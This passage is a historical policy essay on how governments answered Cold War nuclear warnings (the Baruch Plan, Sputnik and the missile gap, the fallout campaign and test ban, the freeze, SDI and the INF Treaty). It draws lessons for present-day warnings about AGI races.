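Matthew Rendall (2026), in *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in*, builds on Sears but puts more weight on timing. When the bomb was new, people disagreed about whether it was an existential threat. Leading scientists and many politicians thought the bomb required international control or even a world government. Truman was half persuaded, and Stalin seems never to have considered the idea.

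The doubters had a point about the weapons that existed. Seven bombs could destroy seven cities, which is horrifying but far from the end of humanity. The scientists were asking governments to give up a real advantage because of what arsenals might become. By the time everyone could see that the scientists had been right, both countries had built alliances, military services and war plans around the bomb, which made it much harder to give up. This is an example of the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology is easiest to control before anyone knows what it will do, and has become entrenched by the time they find out.

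Rendall then asks why people tolerated the danger once they had recognised it. Many believe that nuclear weapons prevent major wars. If so, keeping the weapons means fewer wars, but a far worse one if deterrence ever fails. That trade can look good to any one generation, and even more so to a politician with a few years in office.

Suppose the chance of nuclear war were 1 per cent a year. A president would face a risk of about 4 per cent over a four-year term, but the risk over a century would be about 63 per cent. Each president could reasonably leave the problem to the next, even though the eventual result would probably be a nuclear war. Rendall finds a similar pattern in surveys of the public. Many Americans and Russians have thought that a nuclear war might well kill them, but few name it among their country's biggest problems, because it seems distant and they see nothing they can do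 about it.

On this account, a warning about a rival is most powerful early, while a warning about the danger becomes convincing only later, when it is harder to act on. The argument depends on how one judges deterrence. Someone who thinks deterrence has prevented a third world war, and that governments can keep the yearly risk close to zero, may consider the trade a good one.

Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security*, questions whether the two stories must conflict. A nuclear war would destroy nations along with everything else, so a government that cares only about its own country has a reason to prevent one. In his view, security for humanity will succeed only if states come to see it as part of their national security. Bush and Conant made this kind of argument in 1944, when they told Stimson that secrecy could bring on a race that would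 leave the United States worse off. But the argument works only on officials who believe the danger is near, and Groves had told officials they had twenty years.

### Who speaks for humanity

Sears thought policy should aim to ensure humanity's survival. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, see possible dangers in this aim. The language of security developed around nation states, and they argue that using it for humanity may also bring in a division into "us" and "them", emergency powers, and a sovereign who decides what counts as an emergency. No body represents humanity as a whole, so in practice some government or group of experts will speak in its name. Powerful states could then present their own interests as everyone's. Because a risk, unlike an enemy, may be distant and uncertain, the emergency measures might also spread very widely and never end.

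The Baruch Plan fits Hobson and Corry's worry well, though they do not discuss it. Baruch appealed to the survival of mankind, but under his terms the Soviet Union would open its territory first, the United States would keep its bombs until later stages, and violators might face atomic attack that no veto could block. A suspicious Soviet government could easily conclude that his appeal on behalf of mankind really served the United States.

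The objection is weaker against the earlier plan by Acheson and Lilienthal's consultants. They also spoke for humanity, but they asked the United States to hand its plants to an international body, and they proposed spreading atomic facilities among countries so that none would gain much if the system broke down. Stalin would probably have refused that plan too, since it would also have ended his own programme and let outsiders into his country.

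## Sputnik and the missile gap, 1957 to 1961

By 1957 the United States and the Soviet Union both had hydrogen bombs, and both were developing missiles to carry them between continents. On 4 October that year, the Soviet Union used one of its new rockets, the R-7, to launch the first artificial satellite. Sputnik was a polished metal ball, 22 inches across and weighing 184 pounds. It circled the earth every ninety minutes, sending out radio beeps.

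Nobody in this episode was asking governments to slow down. Soviet leaders wanted to impress the world, and the Americans who raised the alarm wanted their own country to move faster. The episode therefore tests the rival message on its own, and it is a useful test because much of what Americans came to believe about the Soviet Union was false.

### What the launch revealed

Many Americans reasoned that a Soviet rocket that could put a satellite into orbit could also drop a nuclear warhead on Washington. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged this belief. Moscow had recently announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and Khrushchev told The New York Times that only "technically ignorant people" could now doubt it.

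The rocket was powerful, and American officials admitted privately that they had underestimated Soviet rocketry. But a missile force also needs accurate guidance, warheads that fit the rocket, and many rockets ready to fire. According to *Eisenhower for Our Time*, a 2024 book on the president's decisions, Soviet engineers lagged in guidance and had not yet made their warheads small enough for the nose cone. They needed such a big rocket partly because they could not make small instruments or light alloys, but Americans took its size as a sign of strength.

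Khrushchev also said that the United States would have launched a satellite already if it had an ICBM. But in September 1956 an Army team under Wernher von Braun, who had built rockets for Nazi Germany, had sent a missile 682 miles up. American Heritage (1997) reports that its last stage might have reached orbit, but the nose cone held sand because the Army had not been assigned the satellite. President Dwight Eisenhower's administration had assigned it to a separate Navy project, Vanguard, which would not interfere with military missiles and could share its data with foreign scientists. Both superpowers had promised satellites for the International Geophysical Year, a scientific programme that ran from July 1957 to the end of 1958.

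The administration even saw an advantage in coming second. It wanted to photograph the Soviet Union from orbit, and no government protested when Sputnik passed over its territory. That helped establish what NASA's history of the period calls "freedom of space".

### What Eisenhower knew and could not say

Eisenhower's aide Andrew Goodpaster recalled that the president had worried about a Soviet satellite for three years or more before Sputnik, mainly because of what it would reveal about Soviet missiles (Ryan and Keeley, *Sputnik and US Intelligence*).

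Eisenhower also had evidence that his critics lacked. Since 1956 American U-2 spy planes had flown over the Soviet Union at 70,000 feet, photographing a strip up to 3,000 miles long on each flight. The pictures gave no sign that the Soviet military was preparing to deploy ICBMs. Allen Dulles, the director of central intelligence, suggested telling the public that such flights were possible. Eisenhower refused, because he did not want to endanger the programme or admit that the United States was violating Soviet airspace while he hoped to negotiate with Khrushchev. He also feared that boasting of American superiority would push Moscow to spend more. The secrecy mainly kept the facts from Americans, since the Soviet government, according to American Heritage, already knew about the flights but could not yet shoot the planes down.

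Eisenhower's evidence about Soviet missiles was weaker than some accounts suggest. The U-2 flights covered only part of the Soviet Union, and his intelligence agencies kept forecasting hundreds of Soviet missiles until 1961. He had good evidence that the Soviet Union was not ready to attack in 1957, but much weaker evidence about what it would have four years later. Even with the U-2 photographs, he could not have proved that no missile gap was coming.

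### How alarmed Americans were

In the older account, Sputnik terrified Americans, and the Eisenhower Library still writes that they reacted with "a great deal of fear". The historian Robert Divine thought Eisenhower was right to refuse hasty measures but failed an important test of leadership because he could not convince Americans that all was well. In *Eisenhower's Sputnik Moment* (2013), Yanek Mieczkowski questions whether most Americans needed convincing. He argues that politicians and journalists produced the crisis, with help from scientists and defence companies who saw a chance to get more money. Wang (2016), in a review of the book, finds this account of "a press and political panic" rather convincing.

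Many of the polls support Mieczkowski. The social psychologist Donald Michael reviewed them at a seminar a year after the launch, recorded in the International Affairs Seminars of Washington's *American Reactions to Crisis* (1958). In a sample by the Opinion Research Corporation, 13 per cent thought that the United States had fallen dangerously behind, 36 per cent that it was behind but would catch up, and 46 per cent that it was at least level. Only half of the people Gallup polled in Washington and Chicago thought the satellite was a blow to American prestige. In Minnesota, 65 per cent believed that the United States could launch its own satellite within thirty days. Another survey, by Claude Robinson, found that 40 per cent of Americans had dismissed Sputnik without serious thought.

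Other polls suggest more fear. According to American Heritage, Gallup soon found that half of Americans thought the Soviet Union led in missiles and long-distance rockets. By early 1958, more than a third believed that Soviet missiles could wipe out most American cities within hours, and one in three expected a world war by the early 1960s. *The Soviet Sputniks and American Fears*, a 2024 study of letters that Americans wrote to the media, also presents evidence of real worry, though people who write such letters are probably more worried than most.

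The two sets of findings are compatible. Someone can believe that Soviet rockets could destroy Chicago, which was plausible for the near future, without worrying much about it or demanding a crash programme. The more pessimistic answers also came after months of bad news. The belief that Soviet science was superior faded quickly. A University of Michigan survey cited by RussianSpaceWeb found that 26 per cent of Americans held it just after the launch, and about 10 per cent a year later.

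Eisenhower's approval rating is weak evidence either way. It fell from 79 per cent in January 1957 to 57 per cent in November, according to Gallup, but between those polls he sent troops to desegregate a school in Little Rock, Arkansas, and the economy weakened. Robinson concluded that the drop came in the summer and that Sputnik did not add to it.

Michael thought that if Sputnik caused any trauma, it was in Washington. Officials and journalists thought the public was much more alarmed than it was, because they judged its mood by the amount of news coverage. Newspapers quoted alarmed politicians, who in turn read the newspapers. A government can respond to a public panic that hardly exists if the people around it believe the panic is real.

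### The people who raised the alarm

Senator Stuart Symington, a Democrat who hoped to become president, called the satellite proof of "growing Communist superiority" in missiles and blamed Eisenhower's thrift. Lyndon Johnson, the Senate Democratic leader and a rival for the nomination, told colleagues in January 1958 that whoever won the race for space would have "total control over the earth". Republicans joined in, and Senator Jacob Javits of New York called for "a crash program", according to History News Network's *Ike's Wise Restrained Response to Sputnik*. On the day of the launch, von Braun had asked the incoming secretary of defense, Neil McElroy, for permission to launch a satellite in sixty days.

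Some of these people were sincere, and von Braun was right that his team could launch a satellite quickly. But the criticism was selective. That autumn, Time's *The Race to Come* pointed out that the Democratic Congress that accused Eisenhower of skimping on defence had itself cut the defence budget by about $2 billion, despite his public pleas.

The alarm also affected Soviet decisions. Khrushchev had thought of the first satellite as a scientific amusement, but according to Scientific American's *Sputnik Hype Launched One-Sided Space Race*, the outcry in the American press persuaded the Soviets to launch a second. Sputnik II, launched in early November, weighed 1,121 pounds and carried a dog. Its weight implied a rocket strong enough to carry a warhead 5,000 miles, which gave American alarmists better evidence than they had before.

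### The Gaither Report and the money

On 7 November 1957 the Security Resources Panel, a group of outside experts, presented *Deterrence & Survival in the Nuclear Age* (1957) to Eisenhower's National Security Council. It is usually called the Gaither Report, after the panel's first chairman. The Council had authorised the study in April, before Sputnik was launched, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. Eisenhower had wanted advice on a proposal to spend $40 billion on blast and fallout shelters, but the panel examined the whole of American nuclear defence.

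The Gaither report warned that by 1959 a Soviet missile attack might find the American bomber force almost completely vulnerable. It proposed increasing the first planned batch of ICBMs from 80 to 600 and of intermediate-range missiles from 60 to 240. Its most urgent proposals, which also included measures to protect the bombers, would cost $3 billion to $5 billion a year for five years, excluding shelters. The panel based its view of the danger on what the Soviet Union might be able to do, and the historian David Snead has criticised it for never estimating how likely a Soviet attack was.

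Eisenhower told the Council to avoid both panic and complacency. He remarked that a group in the Kremlin would probably adopt the whole programme, whatever it did to the people. He feared that a permanent emergency would turn the United States into a "garrison state" and destroy the way of life the weapons were meant to protect. Within weeks someone leaked the secret report, and in December The Washington Post reported that the panel saw the country in the gravest danger in its history.

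Sputnik, the report and Democratic claims about missiles raised the defence budget by about $2 billion. Eisenhower thought even this unnecessary, though it was well below what the panel had asked for and about as much as Congress had cut earlier in 1957. The increase was around 4 per cent of the $47.35 billion a year that the United States was spending on its military by 1960.

Much of what followed Sputnik had begun before it.

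| What the government did | When | What already existed |
|---|---|---|
| Appointed a presidential science adviser, James Killian | November 1957 | A science advisory committee, which Eisenhower now moved into the White House |
| Launched its first satellite, Explorer | 31 January 1958 | A satellite programme announced in 1955, and the Army rocket tested in 1956 |
| Put military space projects under a new Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) | February 1958 | Separate Army, Navy and Air Force projects |
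| Created the National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA) | Law signed 29 July 1958 | A civilian aeronautics agency founded in 1915, which became NASA |
| Passed the National Defense Education Act | Law signed 2 September 1958 | A plan to support mathematics and science teaching |
| Raised defence spending by about $2 billion | After Sputnik | Missile spending that had grown from $3 million in 1953 to $1.4 billion in 1957 |

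The missile programme would have gone ahead anyway. The Air Force, Army and Navy were already developing two ICBMs and three intermediate-range missiles between them. The Air Force was also working on Minuteman, a solid-fuelled ICBM that crews could keep ready to fire. Eisenhower wanted to avoid buying large numbers of the early liquid-fuelled missiles because better ones would soon replace them.

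The alarm had more effect on civilian institutions. Eisenhower at first wanted the Defense Department to run everything in space and saw little point in exploration. "I don't think we have an enemy on the moon!" he told Republican leaders in February 1958. But Democrats in Congress were proposing their own space agencies, and Killian's committee wanted a civilian one, so within two months Eisenhower had asked Congress to create NASA. Both houses passed the final bill unanimously.

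The National Defense Education Act had more mixed origins. Marion Folsom, the secretary of health, education and welfare, recalled that he and Eisenhower had turned to science teaching before the launch, because the dispute over segregation was blocking their bill to build classrooms. Sputnik then gave the plan momentum. The administration proposed to spend $1.6 billion over four years on teaching, fellowships and scholarships. Congress replaced the scholarships with student loans, which Eisenhower preferred. The word "Defense" in the title helps to explain why a president who disliked federal involvement in schools signed it.

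### How the forecasts went wrong

In the mid-1950s, before the missile gap, American intelligence expected the Soviet Union to have 500 long-range bombers by 1961, against about 100 American ones. Part of the evidence came from a 1955 air show, where the Soviet air force repeatedly flew the same bombers past Western observers. CIA economists later showed that Soviet factories could not be building so many. But analysts assumed that Moscow wanted the means to destroy American forces in a surprise attack, so they decided it must be building missiles instead. The journalist Fred Kaplan pointed out, at a forum recorded in the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, that the estimate for missiles was also 500.

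Political scientists call this kind of exaggeration threat inflation, which means presenting a danger as larger or nearer than the evidence supports. It does not have to involve lying. In the late 1950s it came from honest guesswork, self-interest and Soviet deception.

Howard Stoertz, a CIA officer who had helped to write the estimates, reviewed them in 1968 in a paper included in the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970). With the recollections of the historian John Prados at the Kennedy Library forum and the Air Force's dissent of 1961, the record looks like this:

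| Date of estimate | Soviet ICBMs or launchers |
|---|---|
| Early 1957, before Sputnik | One or a few missiles ready to fire in 1961 |
| December 1957 | Possibly 500 missiles by mid-1960 to mid-1961 |
| February 1960 | 140 to 200 launchers by mid-1961 |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers in place |
| September 1961, Air Force dissent | About 50 launchers in mid-1961 and 250 by mid-1963 |
| Actual number in 1961, according to Kaplan and Prados | Four missiles |

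If Prados is right about early 1957, the analysts were nearly correct before Sputnik and badly wrong within two months of its launch. They had learned that the rocket worked, but that was little evidence of how many the Soviet Union would build. American analysts later concluded that sometime in 1958 Soviet leaders had decided to deploy only a few of the cumbersome first ICBMs and wait for a better model. Eisenhower was making a similar choice about his own liquid-fuelled missiles, but few Americans imagined that Soviet leaders might also be saving money.

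The analysts could see missile tests but had no reliable way to watch factories or search the whole country for launch sites. According to Stoertz, they would have preferred to give no numbers, but defence planners needed them. They also decided that the lack of firm evidence of deployment did not mean there was none. This was logically sound, but it meant that only a full search could lower the estimate. In April 1960 a small group of intelligence officers reported that the only operational ICBM site was the test range at Tyuratam, yet the main estimate had changed little by election day. British analysts, with very similar raw intelligence but different assumptions, forecast the Soviet ICBM force more accurately.

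Khrushchev tried to keep the Americans overestimating Soviet missile strength. He boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and he may have known how well this was working, because a Soviet spy on the staff of the Joint Chiefs had access to the American estimates. The historian Tim Naftali, who has studied the Soviet records, told the forum that Soviet leaders feared an American attack and bluffed to hide their weakness, and that they were not seeking the ability to strike first. The bluff encouraged the United States to build missiles that left the Soviet Union even weaker.

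### The 1960 campaign and the count of 1961

John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap for the Senate in 1958 and for president in 1960. He said the country was losing the "satellite missile race" through complacency, penny-pinching and mismanagement. Parts of the secret estimates reached the public in distorted form. Early in 1960 CIA director Allen Dulles refused to tell senators what the latest estimate contained, but when Senator Stuart Symington asked him to divide 36 by 12, he answered three. By Prados's account, The New York Times reported the next day that Dulles had conceded a three-to-one Soviet lead.

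Kennedy probably believed in the gap. Dulles briefed him on the differing estimates in July 1960, according to Military Wiki, but Congress had learned of the U-2 only that May, when a Soviet missile brought one down. It knew nothing of Corona, the new photographic satellite, which could cover the areas the planes had missed. By about March 1961, Kaplan said, the new defence secretary, Robert McNamara, and the CIA's leaders understood that there was no gap, or that it was in America's favour.

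In September 1961, the intelligence agencies cut their official estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers and judged the force only a limited threat to American nuclear bases, according to the version in the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). The Air Force's intelligence chief dissented and insisted that the threat was serious.

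The United States built about 1,000 ICBMs anyway. When Kennedy asked McNamara why the country had to buy so many, Naftali described the answer as political, because nobody wanted to risk a sudden Soviet programme that would leave America behind four years later. The justification for the build-up had shifted from existing Soviet missiles to ones that might be built. By then the programme also had contracts and supporters in Congress, and the public had heard for three years that it was overdue. The publisher's description of Divine's *The Sputnik Challenge* (1993) calls the result "a real missile gap in reverse".

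It is hard to say how many of the 1,000 missiles were built because of the false estimate. Minuteman was under way before Sputnik, and any president of the period would have bought a large force. But the alarm made it harder to stop at a smaller number. The Soviet Union later matched the build-up, and historians disagree about whether it would have done so without the American example.

Correcting the error was also dangerous. In the autumn of 1961, the deputy secretary of defense announced that the United States was ahead. Although this could reassure Americans, Khrushchev saw it as a threat. According to Naftali, Khrushchev told his colleagues that Washington would now use its strength as they had used their bluff, and he tried to deter it by applying pressure around the world. Naftali believes this led to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Other disputes, especially over Cuba and Berlin,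 also contributed, but the episode fits the security dilemma well.

### Who gained from the false estimate

The Air Force had the most obvious interest in high estimates of Soviet missiles, since they justified more American bombers and missiles for it to operate. According to Naftali, it leaked its own high estimates to the press, where the columnist Joseph Alsop and others repeated them. Its contractors also gained. Gene Poteat, a retired CIA officer who had earlier worked on missile guidance at Bell Telephone Laboratories, remembered that people there sincerely believed the United States was behind, though their information came from the Air Force, which was also their customer. Two of the Gaither panel's members and advisers came from the same laboratories. This does not show that they bent their advice, but few people in the discussion would have lost money if the threat was real.

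The Democrats gained an issue on which Eisenhower, a famous general, looked weak, and Khrushchev gained a few years of prestige. Even the CIA benefited, because its work on Soviet missiles gave it a role in military analysis, which the armed services had regarded as their own.

The low estimates also came from interested parties. Army intelligence often dissented with lower estimates, and the Army had no ICBM program to promote. Kaplan recalled that people in Washington therefore did not take the low figures very seriously. They were right to suspect the Army's motive, but the Air Force had at least as strong a motive to estimate high, and its figures shaped the debate.

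### Why warnings beat reassurance

Eisenhower had led the Allied armies in Europe, which made him as well placed as any president to calm the country on his personal authority. At his press conference five days after the launch, he said that the satellite did not worry him "one iota", but reporters and editorial writers were unconvinced.

Some of that was his own fault. At the same press conference he admitted he wished the United States were further ahead in missiles, and he promised a satellite for December. On 6 December a Vanguard rocket rose about four feet in front of television cameras, fell back and exploded. But better speeches would not have removed two other disadvantages. He was defending his own budget, so his reassurance sounded like an excuse, and the evidence for it was secret.

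His critics risked much less by being wrong. A senator who predicted in 1958 that the Soviet Union would have 500 missiles by 1961 could defend the warning even if the missiles never appeared, by saying that the country was wise to take no chances or that American firmness had changed Soviet plans. A president who said there would be no gap would get little credit for being right, because nothing would happen, and terrible blame for being wrong. Kennedy defended the critics' position by saying that he would rather "err on the side of security".

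There is some sense in that. When nobody knows how many missiles an enemy has, buying extra ones is a form of insurance, which can be reasonable even if the threat turns out to be small. But insurance can cost too much, and voters had no way to hold anyone accountable for overstating the risk. Kennedy became president and Johnson vice-president. In a White House recording, Kennedy jokes with McNamara about having been one of the "patriotic and misguided" people who spread the myth. Some Air Force officers learned nothing from this. Kaplan described briefings as late as the 1970s in which they showed a photograph of a medieval tower in Siberia and said it could contain an ICBM.

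A warning that AGI could kill everyone is also hard to refute, and the people who give it may never have to answer for being wrong. But the missile gap claim served the interests of the Air Force, its contractors and the opposition party, while acting on a warning about AGI would mostly require powerful organisations to give something up. Fewer officials and executives therefore have an interest in supporting it.

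### How far the comparison with AGI goes

Sputnik is evidence only about warnings of a rival's progress. The launch gave no sign that satellites endangered humanity, and von Braun, Symington and Johnson were not trying to prevent a race. If their warnings led to more missiles, the warnings worked as intended. The episode doesn't show how officials respond when the same speaker warns both that a technology may be fatal and that an enemy is close to having it.

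The missile gap episode shows that warnings about a rival can move a government even when the rival is far behind, and that the government may not change course when it learns the truth. It also shows that a determined leader can resist. Eisenhower gave way on about $2 billion in spending, on schools and on a space agency, but he refused most of what the Gaither panel wanted.

A false alarm about AGI would probably be worse than the missile gap, for two reasons. First, satellites eventually settled the missile question because launchers are large and stand in the open, but a photograph of a data centre reveals little about how capable the AI inside is. Second, surplus missiles mostly cost money, although they also added to the dangers of the Cold War. If hurried AGI development can itself cause a catastrophe, a country that races against a rival's imaginary lead risks that catastrophe needlessly.

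Many people nevertheless remember Sputnik fondly and would like a similar shock today. President Barack Obama told Congress in 2011 that "this is our generation's Sputnik moment" and asked for more spending on science and education. Commentators have since called an AI program's victories at Go China's Sputnik moment, and the Chinese AI model DeepSeek America's. The American response to Sputnik did have real benefits. The education law paid for teachers, laboratories and student loans, ARPA later funded the network that grew into the internet, and the United States had launched 31 satellites by the end of 1960. Another article in American Heritage reports that spending on basic research rose from 0.12 per cent of national output in 1953 to 0.38 per cent in 1968, though part of that rise came before Sputnik.

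Within days of Sputnik's launch, Eisenhower told his advisers that people were alarmed and thinking about science, and that perhaps they could put the alarm to some use. But he could not control how others used it. The fear helped secure money for physics teachers, but also for missiles the country did not need. Foust, who edits The Space Review, has cautioned people who want a new Sputnik moment that they may not enjoy living through one.

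## Fallout, the freeze and nuclear winter: when alarm was followed by restraint

While American politicians argued over Soviet missiles, many voters also worried about American bombs. Between the mid-1950s and the mid-1980s, scientists and campaigners warned about fallout from nuclear tests, the arms race, and the effect of nuclear war on the climate. They presented nuclear weapons as a danger whoever held them. Some restraint followed each time, which counts against the idea that warnings make governments race. However, one of the campaigns also helped to bring about an expensive new weapons programme.

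### Fallout and the children's teeth

Until 1958 the nuclear powers did most of their testing in the open air. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, count 231 atmospheric tests by the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain from 1953 to 1958. Radioactive particles from the explosions rose high into the air and later came down as fallout, often thousands of miles away. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb called Bravo exploded in the Pacific with a force of 15 megatons instead of the expected 8. Its fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon, and contributed to the death of one of the crew.

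The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American tests, denied that they harmed anyone's health. But its own studies raised doubts about strontium-90, a fission product that behaves like calcium in the body. It falls on grass, passes into cows' milk and settles in children's bones and teeth. In 1959 it began to show up in American wheat and milk, and The Saturday Evening Post ran the feature "Fallout: The Silent Killer", as the historian Paul Boyer recounts in *From Activism to Apathy*.

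The chemist Linus Pauling had already written a petition in May 1957 for an international agreement to stop nuclear tests. He presented it to the United Nations in January 1958 and put the number of signatures at 11,021, from scientists in 49 countries. Without blaming any particular government, he wrote in the petition that every test damaged the health of people all over the world, and that an agreement was still feasible while only three powers had the bomb.

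The size of the harm was very uncertain. *Science and Peace*, Pauling's Nobel lecture (1963), estimated that fission products from the tests would cause gross defects in about 100,000 children, and that carbon-14, which lasts for thousands of years, would do the same to 1.5 million more. He said the true numbers might be five times larger or smaller, or even further off. In 1962 the Federal Radiation Council put American deaths from leukaemia and bone cancer caused by the tests at between zero and 100,000. But scientists could measure the fallout itself, and parents objected to having it in their children's milk without knowing the exact death toll.

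In St. Louis, researchers collected about 300,000 baby teeth between 1958 and 1970 and measured the strontium-90 in them. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Science and Advocacy Ended Dangerous Nuclear Testing in the United States* credits this type of evidence with convincing leaders to sign a test ban. The most striking result, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Incisors in the heartland*, was that children born in 1963 had about 50 times as much strontium-90 in their teeth as those born in 1950. That result came too late to influence the 1963 treaty, because those children didn't lose their baby teeth until years afterwards. The physician Eric Reiss presented earlier results to the Senate in support of the treaty, but only after the negotiators had finished. If the fallout campaign influenced presidents, it did so through wider public worry.

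### From a moratorium to a treaty

Eisenhower was open to a halt in testing, partly because of how the tests looked abroad. "Everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers," he told his National Security Council in 1954. The Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission wanted to keep testing to stay ahead of the Soviet Union. The science advisers he had brought into the White House after Sputnik gave him a counterargument. In March 1958 a panel under the physicist Hans Bethe reported that a ban would leave the United States ahead in nearly every class of weapon. Days later Moscow announced that it would stop testing, and by the end of the year the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had all stopped.

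Their talks on a permanent ban then ran into the problem of inspection, which had also defeated the Baruch Plan. Other countries could detect a test in the atmosphere from a distance, but a small underground test might pass for an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to inspect suspicious sites. They began by asking for 20 visits a year, and Kennedy was later willing to consider five or six. Khrushchev offered two or three at most. He wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered the Soviet Union was "in a relatively weak position". US Air Force analysts also hindered the talks by greatly overestimating the number of small Soviet earthquakes, which made cheating look easier than it was. Soviet negotiators rightly disputed the numbers, but the work was so secret that the Americans took years to find the mistake.

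In April 1959 Eisenhower offered to ban only atmospheric tests, and Khrushchev refused. In September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet Union started testing again, and the United States soon followed. Pauling estimated that tests in 1961 and 1962, several years after his petition, accounted for three-quarters of the explosive power of all tests up to 1963.

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 made both governments more eager for a deal. In July 1963 they agreed to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, roughly as Eisenhower had proposed four years earlier. The Senate approved the Partial Test Ban Treaty, also called the Limited Test Ban Treaty, by 80 votes to 19.

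In the JFK Library's *Televised Address on Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1963), Kennedy cited national security, fallout, world tension and the spread of nuclear weapons as reasons for the treaty. In private, he and his advisers were especially worried about China, which was close to having a bomb. They hoped a treaty would isolate Beijing, and Kennedy told his negotiator, Averell Harriman, to find out whether Moscow would consider joint action against the Chinese programme. Khrushchev did not take up the suggestion. Fear of a rival can therefore support restraint if the restraint seems likely to hold that rival back.

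However, concern about China does not explain the treaty's terms. Some of Kennedy's advisers recognised that a country can develop a bomb through underground tests, so a treaty aimed mainly at China should have banned those too. The governments banned the tests that caused most of the fallout, which suggests public alarm mattered. But those were also the tests they could detect without inspectors, so the evidence is not conclusive.

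### What the treaty restrained

The treaty did not slow the development of nuclear weapons. The Joint Chiefs of Staff supported it only on conditions, which included further testing, and underground tests became routine. The yearly figures in the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* add up as follows:

| | Tests through 1963 | Tests after 1963 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 347 | 683 |
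| Soviet Union | 221 | 494 |
| All countries | 600 | 1,456 |

The United States averaged about 18 tests a year through 1963 and about 24 a year from then until its last in 1992. But it stopped testing in the atmosphere, as did the Soviet Union and Britain. France and China, which never signed the 1963 test ban treaty, carried out dozens more atmospheric tests. Even so, strontium-90 in children's teeth fell sharply in every country where researchers measured it.

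The campaign had won what most frightened parents wanted, and Boyer describes the years from then until 1980 as a time of apathy about nuclear weapons.

### The freeze

The next mass movement set out to stop the arms race itself. In 1980 Randall Forsberg, a young defence researcher, and several peace groups published a "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race", which asked the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Peace groups had been asking for an American halt, but Forsberg persuaded them that most Americans would support one that bound both sides. Her proposal answered the warning that a rival would get ahead, because the two arsenals were roughly equal and neither country would fall behind if both stopped.

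The idea of a nuclear freeze spread quickly. In June 1982 between 750,000 and a million people marched in New York, in the largest American political rally up to that time. Freeze questions were on the ballot that autumn in ten states, the District of Columbia and 37 cities and counties, which together held about a third of the electorate. According to Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, the freeze won in nine of the states and all but three of the localities. In 1983 polls, an average of 72 per cent of people favoured the freeze and 20 per cent opposed it.

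President Ronald Reagan, who was expanding the American arsenal, responded that a freeze would expose the country to nuclear blackmail and that "foreign agents" had helped to start the campaign. Trump later made a similar accusation when he called the AI slowdown a conspiracy that benefits China. The FBI and CIA had no evidence that the Soviet Union directed or manipulated the freeze movement. Robert McFarlane, later Reagan's national security adviser, ran a group of officials from the Pentagon, the CIA and other agencies who travelled the country to speak against the freeze.

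Congress never imposed a freeze. The House of Representatives rejected an immediate freeze by two votes, according to a Macmillan history textbook. It passed a freeze resolution in 1983, but the Senate voted down a similar one. Reagan easily won re-election in 1984 against a party that had put the freeze in its platform.

The movement may have done more to limit the military budget. The Nation's *Remembering June 12* cites polls in which support for higher military spending fell from 61 per cent in 1981 to 16 per cent in 1985. But annual spending rose from about $158 billion to about $253 billion over the same period, so many people may have felt that the country was now spending enough.

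### Star Wars

On 23 March 1983 Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme for weapons that could destroy nuclear missiles in flight. Santese notes in *The SDI* that the speech surprised even some of his staff. Reagan said that once such a shield worked, nuclear weapons would be "impotent and obsolete" and the superpowers could get rid of them.

The Nation's article describes this as partly an attempt to co-opt the freeze, but accepts that Reagan sincerely wanted to abolish nuclear weapons. He no longer disputed how terrible nuclear war would be; he accepted the movement's point and offered a technology as the solution. The United States spent about $30 billion on the programme over the next decade without deploying a shield. Soviet leaders could see the programme as preparation for a first strike, since a country with even a partial shield might hope to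 attack and then survive a weakened retaliation.

Reagan might well have started SDI without the freeze. He had long disliked a peace that depended on threats of mutual destruction, and physicists such as Edward Teller were promoting missile defence. Public alarm probably influenced when he launched the programme and how he presented it more than his decision to pursue it. Still, SDI is the clearest sign in these cases of a warning contributing to an arms race, even though the campaigners had tried hard to keep the US-Soviet rivalry out of their message.

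### Who caused the INF Treaty

In December 1987 Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. It required the two countries to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, about 2,700 in all. Most of the world's more than 60,000 nuclear warheads were on other weapons, but the treaty abolished a whole class of missiles and allowed inspections inside the Soviet Union, which Stalin and Khrushchev had resisted.

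Wittner gives the peace movement much of the credit. In April 1982, soon after two senators announced a freeze resolution, Reagan began to say that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". In the autumn of 1983 he told his secretary of state, George Shultz, that if "arms control remains an issue" he might propose to the Soviet leader that they eliminate all nuclear weapons. This remark is the best evidence for Wittner's view because it links Reagan's plan directly to political pressure. Gorbachev said that his "new thinking" had absorbed the demands of antiwar organisations, but he was trying to win over Western opinion and so had reason to say this.

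Others credit Reagan's military build-up. "We said 'peace through strength,' and it worked," George Bush claimed in 1992, and the historian John Lewis Gaddis has argued something similar. But Wittner points out in *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament* that Gorbachev and two of his senior officials denied that American military power had intimidated them.

The order of events suggests that Gorbachev made the decisive difference. Reagan first offered to eliminate these missiles in 1981, when the freeze movement was still small, though protests in Western Europe were already huge. Three Soviet leaders turned him down, and Soviet negotiators walked out when new American missiles began to arrive in Europe in late 1983. Gorbachev took office in March 1985 and at first insisted on limits to SDI. He dropped that condition in February 1987 and had a treaty by the end of the year. If SDI had forced him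 to make a deal, he would probably not have settled while the programme was still running.

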